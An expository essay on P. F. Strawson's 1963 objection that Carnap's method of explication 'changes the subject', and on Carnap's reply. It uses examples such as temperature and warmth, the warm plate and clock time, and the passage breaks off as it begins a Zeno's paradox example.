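# Strawson's change-of-subject objection to explication and Carnap's reply

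## What explication is and how the dispute arose

Explication is a method of replacing a concept that has no sharp boundary, but works well enough in daily life or at an early stage of a science, with one that is more exact for certain purposes. Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher and one of the leaders of the Vienna Circle in the 1920s, gave the method its standard description in 1950. In a 1963 essay, the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson (1919–2006) objected that explication does not solve typical philosophical problems about everyday concepts. To lay down rules for a new, exact concept, he wrote, is "to change the subject". Carnap replied in the same volume. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, calls Strawson's essay by far the most influential critique of Carnap's account. Philosophers still disagree about whose argument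 is stronger.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* offers the 2006 definition of "planet" as a simple and largely unproblematic explication. Until then astronomers had no binding definition. They had found many rocky and icy bodies with sizes and orbits like Pluto's, including Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, and the old concept left open whether Eris was a tenth planet. That year the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. All of the nine familiar planets except Pluto met these conditions. People could go on saying most of what they had said about planets, and the new definition settled the borderline cases.

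### Carnap's definition

Carnap described the method in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), a chapter that also appeared in Czech as *O explikaci* (1968). The book is about induction. Scientists say that an experiment confirms a theory, or that present data support quantum theory far more strongly than the data of twenty years earlier did. They understand one another well enough for practical purposes but rarely explain precisely what "confirms" means. Carnap wanted an exact concept of degree of confirmation, and before building one he explained what kind of task this was. De Benedetto (2023) reads the rest of the book as a worked example of the method.

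Carnap first described explication as turning a fairly inexact concept into an exact one, but he corrected himself in the same sentence and spoke of "replacing" the old concept with the new. He called the inexact concept the explicandum and the exact concept proposed to replace it the explicatum. The explicandum may come from everyday language or from an earlier stage of scientific language. The explicatum must have explicit rules for its use, such as a definition that ties it to a well-constructed system of other concepts. In *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, Schroeder and Preston (2019) stress the word "replacing", because by using it Carnap commits himself to more than refining the old concept. Pinder points to a milder wording in Carnap's earlier *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), where the new concept need only be "more exact". The astronomers' definition of a planet fits that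 wording, because it settles the cases that mattered without belonging to any formal system.

Most scientific problems, such as finding the product of 3 and 5 or what happens when an electric current passes through water, can be stated and answered in exact terms. A problem of explication starts from an inexact concept, because an exact one would not need explication. Carnap concluded that nobody can decide in an exact way whether a proposed explicatum is right, and he added that the question of right or wrong makes no good sense here. People can still ask whether a proposal is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival.

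Carnap argued that because nobody can state the explicandum with full exactness at this stage, the people discussing it must do all they can to make it practically clear, or their discussion will be futile. By his test, one person understands another's term well enough when he can correctly predict how the other will apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. Carnap complained that philosophers often skip this step. They ask "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" and begin answering without checking whether the word is clear enough to start from.

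To clarify a term, one simply gives examples of the intended use, examples of uses to set aside, and a few rough synonyms. Someone explicating "salt" can say that he means the word in its kitchen sense, not in the wide sense it has in chemistry. He gives an explication only when he proposes "sodium chloride", or NaCl, as the explicatum. With "true", Carnap set aside "a true democracy" and "a true friend" and kept the sense in which people call statements and reports true, roughly "accurate" or "neither mistaken nor a lie". For an explicatum, he pointed to the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for formalized languages.

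### The four requirements

Carnap asked four things of an explicatum, each of them to a sufficient degree.

An explicatum is similar to its explicandum if people can use it in most cases where they have so far used the explicandum. Carnap did not require close similarity and allowed considerable differences.

Exactness means that the rules for using the explicatum are explicit and connect it with a system of scientific concepts. Carnap did not define exactness itself, but he was sympathetic to the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess's comparative notion of precision. For Naess, an expression U is more precise than an expression T if U has at least one admissible interpretation, every admissible interpretation of U is also one of T, and T has others that U lacks.

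A concept is fruitful if it is useful for stating many general truths. These are laws of nature for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one.

Simplicity is the least important of Carnap's four requirements. It concerns the form of the concept's definition and of the laws in which the concept occurs. Carnap held that it normally matters only when choosing between concepts that are otherwise about equally good.

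A more fruitful concept may be less similar to the one it replaces, as Carnap's example of "fish" shows. Before zoology, the word meant roughly "animal that lives in water", and people who applied it to whales and seals made no mistake. Zoologists replaced this concept with a much narrower one, that of a cold-blooded vertebrate that breathes through gills, which Carnap labelled "piscis" to distinguish it from the old one. They could have defined a concept that included whales just as exactly. They preferred piscis because cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have a great deal in common, while animals that merely live in water share little else, so the narrower concept permits many more general statements. Carnap therefore held that the zoologists had changed a rule of language because of factual discoveries, and had not, as is usually said, refuted an old belief that whales are fish. By replacement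 he meant that scientists no longer need the old word, because they can say most of what they said with it in terms of the new one, though often they have to rebuild the sentence rather than just swap the words.

### "Warmer" and "temperature"

Carnap's most detailed example, which Strawson later used against him, begins with the ordinary concept *warmer*, understood as a comparison between sensations of heat on the skin. The explicatum, *temperature*, is a different type of concept. Carnap divided scientific concepts into classificatory ones, which sort things into kinds (warm, cold), comparative ones, which state a relation of more or less (warmer than), and quantitative ones, which assign numbers (temperature). He thought each type was more powerful than the one before because it allows more exact descriptions and more comprehensive laws.

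Similarity here means that when x feels warmer than y, x usually, but not always, has the higher temperature. A man who enters a moderately heated room first from an overheated room and later from the cold outdoors will feel that it is warmer the second time, even if the thermometer shows the same temperature or a slightly lower one. Carnap did not count this against the concept of temperature. People who are used to thermometers trust the thermometer over their sensations, so the man will say that he thought the room was warmer but was mistaken. Carnap took this to show that the word "warmer" has itself changed its meaning, from a comparison of sensations to "having a higher temperature".

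The requirement also applies in only one direction. If x does not feel warmer than y, x may still have the higher temperature, since people cannot feel small differences. A physicist could define a concept on which two bodies have equal temperature whenever nobody can feel a difference between them. This concept would match the explicandum better than the one physicists actually use, but Carnap thought it would be very inconvenient. People may feel no difference between a and b, or between b and c, but still feel one between a and c. "Equal in temperature" would then hold for the first two pairs but not the third, which is impossible if each body's temperature is a single number.

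Temperature does well on the other requirements. It is exact because its rules of use refer to thermometers, which discriminate more finely than the skin. Pinder cites the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, as an example of its fruitfulness. The law relates the pressure p and volume V of an amount n of gas to its temperature T through a constant R. Both the method of measurement and the laws are simple.

Carnap then varied the history to see how much each of these merits counts. If people could see that mercury expands when it touches a warmer body but could not measure the expansion, they could not define temperature. They could still define an exact comparative concept as the explicatum of *warmer*. If they could measure the expansion and so define temperature, but had never found an important law containing it, they would drop the quantitative concept as unfruitful and again use the comparative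 one. Exact rules of measurement are therefore not enough. Carnap remarked that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests and later abandoned it because the laws they hoped for never appeared.

Carnap also did not think that a set of axioms amounts to an explication. Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic yield all the usual formulas, such as 3 + 2 = 5, but they leave the symbol "5" without an interpretation, and infinitely many different systems of objects satisfy them. They therefore don't settle what it means to say that a man has five fingers on his right hand. Gottlob Frege, and Bertrand Russell after him, defined the number words in logical terms whose meaning was already fixed, so that a person can find out whether the sentence about the fingers is true. Carnap held that only a definition of this kind explicates the number words people use for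 counting, because an explicatum must apply to what people used the explicandum to talk about.

### How the two camps formed

Strawson and Carnap inherited a common problem from an older programme of philosophical analysis. Early in the twentieth century, Russell and others held that many sentences mislead philosophers because their grammar hides their logical form, and that the remedy is a paraphrase that shows that form. Russell's model was his treatment of phrases beginning with "the". "The king of France is bald" seems to be about a particular man, which makes it puzzling that the sentence has a meaning when France has no king. Russell paraphrased it as "There is one and only one king of France, and he is bald". The paraphrase doesn't refer to a particular man, so it is meaningful even though France has no king, and it is simply false.

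Strawson made his reputation in 1950 by attacking this paraphrase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he argued that speakers often use such a phrase to pick something out for their hearers, and that in doing so they do not assert that the thing exists. Someone who heard a remark about the present king of France would be more likely to reply "You must be under a misapprehension" than "That is false". In *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), Strawson made a similar case about "and", "or" and "if", arguing that their everyday meanings differ significantly from those of the symbols logicians use for them.

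The programme ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. J. O. Urmson, Strawson's Oxford colleague, described it at a colloquium where both men spoke. According to Overgaard's summary in *Royaumont Revisited* (2010), Urmson said that Russell's method had considerable success in logic and mathematics, but that outside those fields people hardly ever found a proposed paraphrase to be a convincing translation of the original.

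According to Strawson, the programme required philosophers to restate a troublesome sentence in exact terms without changing its meaning. Once it became plain that they could seldom do both, the programme's heirs had to choose. Some kept the exact paraphrase and gave up sameness of meaning. Strawson called them constructionists, because they clarify concepts by building exact systems, and Carnap was the leading example. Others gave up the paraphrase to keep the ordinary meaning. They set out to describe how people use expressions such as "I know" or "Do you see" in ordinary circumstances, because they believed that a question which arises in ordinary words calls for an understanding of those words. Strawson himself used this descriptive method, which he defined in his 1963 essay as the attempt to describe "the complex patterns of logical behaviour" found in everyday concepts.

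The division is less sharp than these labels suggest. Carnap's similarity requirement is a weaker form of the old demand for sameness of meaning, and his informal clarification of the explicandum is itself modestly descriptive. Strawson described Carnap's method as constructing a formal system using axioms and definitions. Pinder considers this description too narrow, since an explicatum need not be fully formal.

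### The texts and their dates

The exchange appeared in *The Philosophy of Rudolf Carnap* (1963), which Paul Arthur Schilpp edited as the eleventh volume of the Library of Living Philosophers. Books in this series collect essays on a philosopher and his replies. The Library of Living Philosophers' *Rudolf Carnap* page lists 26 essays, including Strawson's "Carnap's Views on Constructed Systems versus Natural Languages in Analytic Philosophy". It directly follows an essay by the Dutch logician E. W. Beth on the advantages of constructed systems. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch lists Strawson's essay at pages 503–518 and Carnap's reply at pages 933–940.

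Strawson made many of the same points in "Analysis, Science, and Metaphysics", a paper he gave at a colloquium on analytic philosophy at the Abbey of Royaumont. The proceedings came out in French in 1962, and Richard Rorty included an English version of the paper and the discussion that followed it in his anthology *The Linguistic Turn* (1967).

Marion (2018), in *Was Royaumont merely a dialogue de sourds?*, dates the Royaumont colloquium to 8–13 April 1958. Overgaard found years from 1958 to 1961 in the literature, and a guess by Strawson himself at the early 1950s, but also settles on 1958. His evidence includes the French publisher and the preface to a 1960 book by W. V. Quine, who also spoke at the colloquium. Rorty's anthology gives 1961, as the contents list on Chicago Reference's page for *The Linguistic Turn* shows, but that date is almost certainly wrong because J. L. Austin spoke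 at Royaumont and died in February 1960. Strawson therefore presented his contrast between the two methods five years before the Carnap volume appeared, although the publication dates do not show which of the two papers he wrote first.

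## Strawson's objection: a precise replacement does not answer the original question

In his 1963 essay, Strawson compared Carnap's method of clarifying concepts with his own descriptive method. He conceded early on that there can hardly be a dispute between the two if Carnap's method is only a way of preparing an idea for use in a science. He doubted that scientists often use concepts as formal as logicians would like, but he did not object to a scientist replacing an everyday concept with an exact and fruitful one for scientific purposes. On this view, neither the astronomers who redefined "planet" nor the physicists who introduced temperature made a philosophical mistake.

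Strawson denied that a precise replacement clarifies the concepts people use outside science or solves the philosophical problems those concepts raise. Schroeder and Preston, who side with him, point out that many of the concepts that most concern philosophers are everyday ones that almost everybody uses, such as knowledge, truth, identity, justice and virtue.

Strawson argued the point twice, with a different objection for each of two aims a person might have in building an explicatum. One aim is to make it useful in a science, and the other is to keep it very close to the ordinary concept. Pinder connects these aims with a distinction Jonah Schupbach drew when he asked how to weigh similarity against fruitfulness, two of Carnap's four requirements. Someone building an explicatum for science puts fruitfulness first and makes it as similar to the explicandum as that allows. Someone who wants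 to understand the explicandum better gives similarity priority, and seeks as much fruitfulness as is compatible with it.

### What it takes to solve a philosophical problem

Both objections rest on Strawson's account of what a philosophical problem is. In the central case, a person reflects on some concepts and is driven to a view that seems paradoxical or unacceptably strange (p. 515). Pinder illustrates this with a familiar argument about dreams. A man sitting in his armchair reflects that some dreams are indistinguishable from waking experience. He infers that his present experience is compatible with his being in such a dream, so he does not know that he isn't dreaming, and therefore does not know that he is sitting in an armchair. When he thinks about what knowledge is, every step seems right to him, yet he can't accept the conclusion, because surely he does know where he is sitting.

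Strawson thought that to solve a problem of this kind, a philosopher must show either that some step in the argument is unsound or that the conclusion is acceptable after all. He must also give a diagnosis, explaining why the unsound step seemed sound or why the acceptable conclusion seemed unacceptable. A philosopher who simply insists that the man knows he is in his armchair has not solved the problem, because the man already believed that. He also finds the argument convincing, and will until somebody shows him what misled him.

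Schroeder and Preston add that philosophical problems often take the form "How is it possible that p?", where nobody doubts that p is true. The man in the armchair can ask how it is possible that he knows where he is, given what he has just admitted about dreams. If a philosopher offers him a new definition of knowledge on which he plainly does know, the man learns that he satisfies the definition, but he still cannot see where his reasoning went wrong.

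Much of the disagreement between Strawson and Carnap comes from this demand for a diagnosis. According to Schroeder and Preston, a person using the descriptive method works on his own partial and unclear view of shared concepts, so anyone else with the same puzzle has to repeat the work for himself. A person using explication changes the concepts. If the new ones produce fewer puzzles, other people can learn them, and some may never meet the old puzzles. Schroeder and Preston count this as a real benefit, but they hold that the person who made the change has moved away from the old problems without solving them.

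Strawson assumes that the trouble comes from the concepts. Pinder notes that a philosopher who follows Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam may reject this. On their view, what a concept stands for depends on causal and historical links between people's use of it and things in the world, so people can be badly wrong about what they are talking about. A philosopher who applies this view to knowledge will say that the dream argument exposes a confusion about knowledge itself, and that clarifying the concept is irrelevant. Strawson's two objections concern problems that arise when people reflect on their concepts, which he took to be the typical case.

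Strawson named two aims for philosophers besides solving puzzles. One is to explain why people have the concepts and kinds of discourse they have. He wanted to know why this conceptual framework comes naturally to human beings, given what they are like, rather than to trace its history. The other is to examine concepts for their own sake. Both aims fit the rest of his philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tried throughout his work to identify the most fundamental concepts in ordinary thought, such as body, person, space and time, and causation, and he argued that people can rightly use them without reducing them to some supposedly more respectable basis. A philosopher with either aim gains little from replacing a concept, since the original is what he wanted to study.

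### Concepts that scientists build for science

Strawson's first argument concerns explicata that scientists build to be exact and fruitful in their own field. Pinder observes that Strawson never quite stated the link between a concept's purposes and the puzzles it produces. The numbered reconstruction below adds that link as the fifth premise.

1. People use everyday concepts for many purposes, while scientists use scientific concepts for few.
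2. What a concept is like depends on the purposes for which people use it.
3. A concept that scientists design for their own few purposes therefore cannot do everything that the everyday concept does.
4. Typical philosophical puzzles about an everyday concept arise from its everyday uses.
5. The scientific concept lacks some of those uses, so the same puzzles do not arise for it.
6. To solve a puzzle, a philosopher must show what is wrong with the original argument and why it seemed right.
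7. The mere fact that the puzzle does not arise for the scientific concept shows neither of these things.

Strawson concluded that laying down rules for an exact and fruitful scientific concept does not solve a typical philosophical problem about an everyday one. He wrote on page 506 that to do this is "to change the subject". The phrase does not appear in the parallel passage of the Royaumont paper.

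Strawson gave examples of the varied purposes everyday language serves. People plead in court, judge one another's characters and actions, and describe how things look, sound and feel. Any of these activities can leave people perplexed about the concepts they are using. Scientists use language in highly specialized ways, whether they work with formal systems or experiments, so Strawson thought their concepts could not replace those in "the language of the drawing-room, the kitchen, the law courts and the novel".

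He was cautious in saying that concepts depend on purposes, and he allowed that some concepts serve more than one kind of purpose. Schroeder and Preston support the idea with a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a machine turned one person into two indistinguishable copies. Would both be identical with the original person? Schroeder and Preston think the question has no correct answer, because people did not develop their concept of personal identity for a world with such machines. They do not regard this as a defect. The concept still serves a bank clerk who needs to check whether a customer is the man who opened the account. A philosopher could define an exact concept that yields an answer about the copies, but that answer would come from the philosopher's stipulation. Someone puzzled about the copies would still not know whether anything in the ordinary concept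 favours it.

Strawson's best-known illustration of the first argument is a man who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart, and is handed a textbook on physiology. Everything in the textbook may be true, and the organ it describes is called a "heart", but the man wanted to understand people's feelings. Strawson thought that a philosopher makes the same sort of mistake when he offers formal definitions of scientific terms to someone who wants to understand an everyday concept. The comparison overstates his case because the two senses of "heart" have so little to do with each other. No careful follower of Carnap would propose replacing one with the other, since the replacement would fail the similarity requirement. *Warm* and *temperature* are much closer in meaning, so Strawson would have a stronger argument if he could show that even temperature leaves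 a puzzle about warmth unsolved.

The argument needs only the claim that people who design a concept for use in science will end up with one that does not produce certain puzzles the old concept is known to produce. As Pinder points out, it does not need a sharp line between everyday and scientific concepts. The claim about puzzles is the fifth premise, and it is the one most open to challenge. Strawson supported it with examples but offered no general proof. Schroeder and Preston remark that scientific and formal concepts have raised philosophical problems of their own, but Strawson needs only the claim that they do not raise the same ones. If a philosopher found an exact concept that raised the old puzzle step for step, the first argument would not apply to it.

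### The warm plate

Strawson remarked that concepts of what people see, hear and feel have caused much perplexity. His example concerns warmth, Carnap's own favourite case. The same object can feel warm to one man and cold to another, and the question is whether it follows that the object is really neither warm nor cold nor cool, and has no property of that kind. Strawson thought that a philosopher can answer such questions, or at least make plain the facts that lead people to ask them, but not by working with the scientific concepts of temperature, wavelength and frequency.

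Strawson did not write out the argument behind the question. Pinder reconstructs it with an example in which two people, Jessica and Luke, touch the same plate, and then tries to rebuild the argument using Carnap's explicatum.

| Step | With "warm" and "cold" | With "temperature" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. | The plate feels to Jessica as if it has a high temperature and to Luke as if it has a low one. |
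| 2 | Nothing can be both warm and cold. | Nothing can have both a high and a low temperature. |
| 3 | There is no reason to say that just one of them is wrong. | There is no reason to say that just one of them is wrong. |
| 4 | So the plate is neither warm nor cold, and has no other property of that kind. | So the plate has no temperature. |

In the version with "warm", each step seems somewhat plausible, but most people would still reject the conclusion that plates are never warm. In the version with "temperature", the third step is plainly false, so the argument doesn't reach its strange conclusion. If anything above 30 °C counts as a high temperature and a thermometer on the plate reads 40 °C, Jessica is right and Luke is wrong. Nobody finds this puzzling, because physicists define temperature using thermometers, and a person's sensations can mislead them about it.

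Pinder suggests that the difference arises because people perhaps use "warm" both to describe a quality of an object and to convey how the object feels to them, but use "temperature" only to describe a quality. If he is right, the puzzle arises because the two uses of "warm" conflict. People accept the second step because they are thinking of a quality of the plate, which it cannot both have and lack. They accept the third because they are thinking of sensations, and neither Jessica nor Luke has special authority over what the other feels. The puzzle no longer arises with "temperature" because physicists left out the second use when they built that concept.

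It does not follow that they have solved it. Pinder quotes a remark by the philosopher James Justus that applies here: "Desertion does not constitute illumination." The plate's temperature need not match anyone's sensation, but nobody can simply infer from this that its warmth need not either. Luke may be wrong about the temperature without being wrong when he says that the plate is cold. If someone did justify the inference, and so proved that the third step is false for "warm" as well, he would know which step to reject. But he would still have to explain why it is odd to tell a man with his hand on a plate that he is mistaken about whether it is warm.

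A defender of Carnap could reply that people who grew up with thermometers already treat warmth much as they treat temperature, like the man in Carnap's example of the heated room. This reply partly supports Strawson. If "warmer" has changed its meaning, as Carnap concluded, the man's new judgement cannot settle a question asked in the old sense. But the example also counts against the sweeping claim that scientific concepts cannot take over everyday language, since one apparently did, at least in part. A philosopher can find out how far it did only by looking at how people now use the word "warm", because the definition of temperature will not show this.

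Pinder reports a suggestion from an anonymous referee that illustrates what a solution with a diagnosis might look like. Perhaps the word "warm" expresses two concepts, one for an objective property and one for a subjective one. If Jessica and Luke are talking about the objective property, there is reason to say that just one of them is wrong, so the third step fails. If they are talking about the subjective one, the plate can be warm to Jessica and cold to Luke at the same time, so the second step fails. Neither reading makes both steps true, and the argument seemed sound because people conflate the two concepts. Pinder sets this possibility aside and assumes for his own purposes that there is only one concept. But the suggestion has the form Strawson wanted, because it identifies the error and explains why people make it, and a philosopher can state and test it without introducing a new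 exact concept.

### Concepts that philosophers build to resemble ordinary ones

Instead of temperature, Carnap's followers can propose an exact concept that stays as close as possible to the ordinary one in the respects that matter for the puzzle. Strawson discussed this option on pages 510–514 and raised a different objection to it.

1. An explicatum that resembles an everyday concept can throw light on a puzzle about that concept only if someone states exactly how the two are alike and how they differ wherever the puzzle arises.
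2. He cannot state this within the constructed system and has to use words that do not belong to it.
3. To state it accurately, he has to describe how the everyday concept works.
4. That description may solve the puzzle by itself.

Strawson concluded that the explicatum can help but must remain "ancillary", and that the description provides most of the clarification. He held that explanations given outside the system, which he called extra-systematic remarks, "give life and meaning to the whole enterprise" when the purpose is philosophical clarification, though a logician may regard them as mere trimmings. He wanted more than the interpretation that Carnap had found missing from Peano's axioms. Even when everyone knows what a system's symbols mean, a person puzzled about an everyday concept still has to learn how those symbols relate to that concept.

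Pinder applies this to the plate example. A philosopher introduces two new concepts, warm′ and cold′. An object is warm′ at a given moment if a typical healthy human being at room temperature would have one particular kind of sensation on touching it then, and cold′ if they would have another. When she restates the argument with these concepts, its third step is false. Nothing is both warm′ and cold′, but there is now a reason to say that just one of Jessica and Luke is wrong, since a typical person would have one sensation and not the other. She can also explain why it seems that neither of them can be wrong. At first sight, they have an equal claim to represent the typical healthy human being, and people tend to forget that two healthy people can have different sensations in the same circumstances.

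This answer is much better than the one with temperature. Strawson would not say that it changes the subject, but he would ask what makes it an answer to a question about warmth. It is one only if people's ordinary judgements of warmth are connected to what a typical person would feel. If people use "warm" only to report their own sensations, then Luke is not wrong to call the plate cold, and facts about warm′ do not help solve his puzzle. So the philosopher has to show that the connection exists by describing how people use the word. Once she has done so, she can give the same solution without the new concepts, by saying that people call a thing warm if it would feel warm to a typical person, and that each person assumes he is typical but is sometimes wrong.

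Pinder remarks that warm′ is probably too loose to count as an explicatum. The philosopher would have to say more precisely which sensations she means and who counts as typical. If she specified an age range and a skin temperature for the typical person, the concept would be more exact and might be useful to someone who designs heating systems, but it would explain no more about why Jessica and Luke were puzzled.

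Strawson did allow that a constructed concept can be a useful model to compare with an everyday one. Schroeder and Preston think that such models help mainly by differing from ordinary concepts, because the differences reveal peculiarities that might otherwise go unnoticed. For example, in the simplest systems of logic, a sentence of the form "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so "If Paris is in Spain, then seven is an even number" is true. Hardly anyone would accept that sentence in conversation. By asking why not, a student can use the formal rule to learn something about English, namely that people normally expect some connection between the two halves of an "if" sentence.

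Strawson also warned that using formal systems as models can hinder philosophers in describing everyday concepts. These concepts behave in extremely diverse ways, while those in a formal system behave in only a few. A philosopher who focuses on the system may therefore overlook whatever it cannot represent.

The second objection assumes that the extra-systematic remarks are not part of the explication. Pinder observes that this depends on what "explication" means. If it means the act of replacing one concept with another, the remarks only justify the act. If it means the whole process leading to the replacement, from clarifying the explicandum to comparing the candidates, the remarks are part of it, and it makes no sense for Strawson to belittle the process by praising one of its parts. Pinder does not think this matters much. Strawson doubted the value of replacing the old concept with the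 new one, whatever the rest of the process is called.

Carnap's description of the method suggests a further difference, which does not depend on the word. His test of whether people have made an explicandum clear enough covers only simple, ordinary cases, which is too low a standard for Strawson's purpose. Jessica and Luke understand each other well about soup, bathwater and summer afternoons, and could easily pass Carnap's test. But they are puzzled by a case that is not simple, and they need a description that covers it. Carnap's similarity requirement has the same gap, because an explicatum can agree with the explicandum in most cases and differ from it in exactly the cases that cause the puzzle. So even if the remarks count as part of explication, Strawson asked considerably more of them than Carnap did.

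Schroeder and Preston set out what Strawson's confidence in description presupposes. Anyone who prefers the descriptive method has to believe that philosophy essentially involves analysing concepts, and that the best way to get at those concepts is to study how people talk outside philosophy. They also have to believe that philosophers who study such talk can discover the norms that govern it, and not merely regularities in what people say. Schroeder and Preston think that nobody on Carnap's side has refuted these beliefs, but they concede that conceptual analysis would make little sense without them. The second objection would then lose its force, since it relies on description to do what the explicatum alone cannot.

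The objection is also weaker than its tone suggests. Strawson wrote that an accurate description of the everyday concept *may* solve the problem by itself, but he did not show that it always will. In the example of the plate, the philosopher can drop the new concepts once she has described the old ones, but in other puzzles she might not have found the solution, or been able to establish it, without an exact concept to reason with.

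### What Strawson did and did not claim

Pinder argues that most commentators have misread Strawson's essay. They usually quote its passages about the physiology textbook and about changing the subject, and report Strawson as saying that explication in philosophy is irrelevant or illuminates nothing. Pinder finds this reading in Patrick Maher, Erik Olsson, Justus, Schupbach and several others. Both passages come from pages 505 and 506, where Strawson was discussing concepts that scientists build for science. He did not repeat the charge when he turned to concepts that philosophers build to resemble ordinary ones. He accepted that these can help to solve philosophical problems and disputed only how much of the credit they deserve.

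Strawson's charge is narrow even where he does make it. On Pinder's reading, a philosopher changes the subject only if he drops the everyday concept that gives rise to the puzzle and offers a scientific concept in its place as the solution. A physicist who introduces the concept of temperature but keeps using the word "warm" does not do this, because Jessica and Luke can still state their puzzle and look for a solution.

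Pinder also disagrees with Schupbach, who reads Strawson as complaining that an exact explicatum is always too dissimilar to an inexact explicandum to illuminate it. This reading partly fits the first objection, because temperature differs from warmth in the very respect that produced the puzzle. It does not fit the second objection, where Strawson granted that the explicatum might be very close to the ordinary concept but complained that someone must still explain how the two are related. Better evidence of similarity would not answer that complaint, because the evidence would itself be part of the explanation he was asking for.

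Schroeder and Preston read Strawson's concessions less generously than Pinder does. They agree that he allowed philosophers to use formal concepts as objects of comparison, but they deny that this rescues Carnap's method, because Carnap meant explicata to replace everyday concepts, not to be compared with them. The disagreement is mostly about how broadly to use the term "explication", and it does not change what an opponent of Strawson has to show. Strawson admitted that exact concepts could be useful to philosophers, so examples of their usefulness are not enough to refute him. To answer his first objection, an opponent needs a case in which someone replaced an everyday concept with a scientific one and thereby explained why the old puzzle had seemed compelling. To answer the second, the opponent needs a case in which the exact concept achieved something that a description of ordinary use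 could not have.

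## Carnap's reply: a better tool for a particular purpose

Carnap replied to Strawson in the same volume, under the heading "P. F. Strawson on Linguistic Naturalism". He took Strawson to deny that an explication in a technically constructed language can help solve a philosophical problem, and he wrote that he was "firmly convinced" that it can (p. 934). Pinder points out that Strawson had not denied this, since Strawson had accepted that an exact concept can help if it resembles the ordinary one.

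The rest of Carnap's reply does bear on the objection. Its central idea, as Maher summarises it in *Explication Defended* (2007), is that an explication supplies improved concepts that can serve the same purposes as the ordinary concepts that created the puzzle, and that people solve the puzzle by using the new concepts wherever the old ones cause trouble. Carnap supported this idea with four arguments.

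### The continuum between everyday and scientific concepts

Carnap complained that Strawson had separated everyday concepts sharply from scientific ones, although the two form a continuum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he argued that the precision of constructed languages had historically grown very gradually, so any dividing line would be arbitrary. He also gave examples of scientific explicata that later entered everyday language: "at 4:30 P.M.", "temperature", and "speed" as a quantity (p. 936).

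He also denied that an explicatum has to belong to a technical language. It need only be more precise than the explicandum, and how far a philosopher moves away from ordinary language depends on what is useful in each case. For example, a constructionist may propose that people use "or" only in its non-exclusive sense in certain philosophical discussions (p. 937). In ordinary English, "or" can exclude having both, as it normally does when a menu offers soup or salad, or it can allow both, as when a museum discount for students or pensioners covers a pensioner who is also a student. Under Carnap's rule, "p or q" is true whenever both parts are true, so nobody has to guess which sense a speaker intends.

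Schroeder and Preston call the complaint about a sharp separation ungrounded. Strawson contrasted "concepts of daily life" with "scientific concepts", but Carnap drew much the same distinction. Both could accept that the difference is one of degree, and Strawson's argument does not depend on a sharp line.

The example of clock time is more damaging to Strawson's objection than the complaint about boundaries. People who can say "4:30 p.m." can arrange to meet far more accurately than people who can say only "late afternoon", and they don't need science to do it. Strawson had written that scientific concepts could not replace the language of the kitchen and the law courts, but people now use clock time in both.

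But people also kept the phrase "late afternoon", which still raises a puzzle. It is late afternoon at 4:30, and one second cannot turn late afternoon into night. Applying this rule 18,000 times leads to the conclusion that it is still late afternoon at 9:30. The clock helps us state the argument but not find the wrong step. A town council could rule that late afternoon ends at 6 p.m., which would settle when parking becomes free but wouldn't explain why each step had seemed right. An explicatum can therefore become indispensable in daily life without solving a puzzle about the concept it partly replaced.

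Kemp (2023), in *Carnap, Quine, and Williamson*, describes how Carnap and Quine would treat puzzles of this kind. These puzzles seldom trouble people in practice, because people adjust their usage to avoid them. Scientists can avoid them by giving up the vague word, for example by saying only that one thing is bigger than another and never that something is big.

Carnap's reply also bears on Strawson's interest in why people have the concepts they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap denied that a language such as present-day English is a permanent or essential part of the human mind. People could have grown up with very different languages, so he saw no reason to regard constructed languages as parasitic on the language people happen to speak. Strawson could answer that the fundamental concepts he cared about most are not peculiar to English. Carnap's point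 is stronger when applied to the future, because if later generations can grow up with better concepts, they need not inherit every puzzle that troubles people now.

### Whether people know how to use their own words

Strawson thought that the people who raise philosophical problems know very well how to use the concepts involved. Carnap replied that they believe they know, but "often deceive themselves" (p. 935). In certain critical contexts, he wrote, ordinary usage leads to unanswerable questions and even contradictions, which shows that people are not completely clear about the correct usage. A philosopher can help them by showing that something is wrong with their usage. Carnap's example was a misinterpretation of the expressions that describe motion, which led to Zeno's paradoxes, ancient Greek arguments that seem to prove that nothing can move.

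Schroeder and Preston think this example undermines the argument. The person who misinterpreted the expressions was a philosopher, and people who use them to say that they are walking to market have no difficulty. An instrument's failure in an unusual situation does not show that its owner never knew how to use it. Schroeder and Preston add that Carnap overlooked a distinction familiar since G. E. Moore. A person can know what a word means, in the sense that they can use and understand it, without being able to give a correct analysis of its meaning.

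Carnap had drawn a similar distinction in 1950, saying that people understand an explicandum well enough in practice but "far from" perfectly in theory. By his own test of practical understanding, which covers simple, ordinary cases, people who can't answer Zeno understand the word "move" perfectly well, so he was wrong to infer that they don't know how to use it. He could have made the weaker claim that their success with ordinary cases is no evidence that they will reason correctly about unusual ones. That weaker claim is true and is enough to explain why someone might want a more explicit rule.

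Schroeder and Preston also doubt that anyone could design concepts that produce no philosophical problems in any context. Frege's definition of number, which Carnap admired, supports their doubt. It belonged to a system with fully explicit rules, from which Russell derived a contradiction in 1902. Carnap could fairly answer that the explicit rules helped logicians trace the contradiction to a particular axiom, whereas nobody can write down all the rules of ordinary English.

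Other philosophers shared Carnap's dissatisfaction with ordinary usage. In 1961 Grover Maxwell and Herbert Feigl, a former member of the Vienna Circle, published "Why Ordinary Language Needs Reforming". Rorty reprinted it in *The Linguistic Turn*, paired with Manley Thompson's "When Is Ordinary Language Reformed?", according to the contents list from Chicago Reference.

### Zeno's paradox as a test

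We can use one of Zeno's arguments to check how much an exact concept contributes. Suppose a woman walks one metre at one metre per second. She must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. The argument has four steps.

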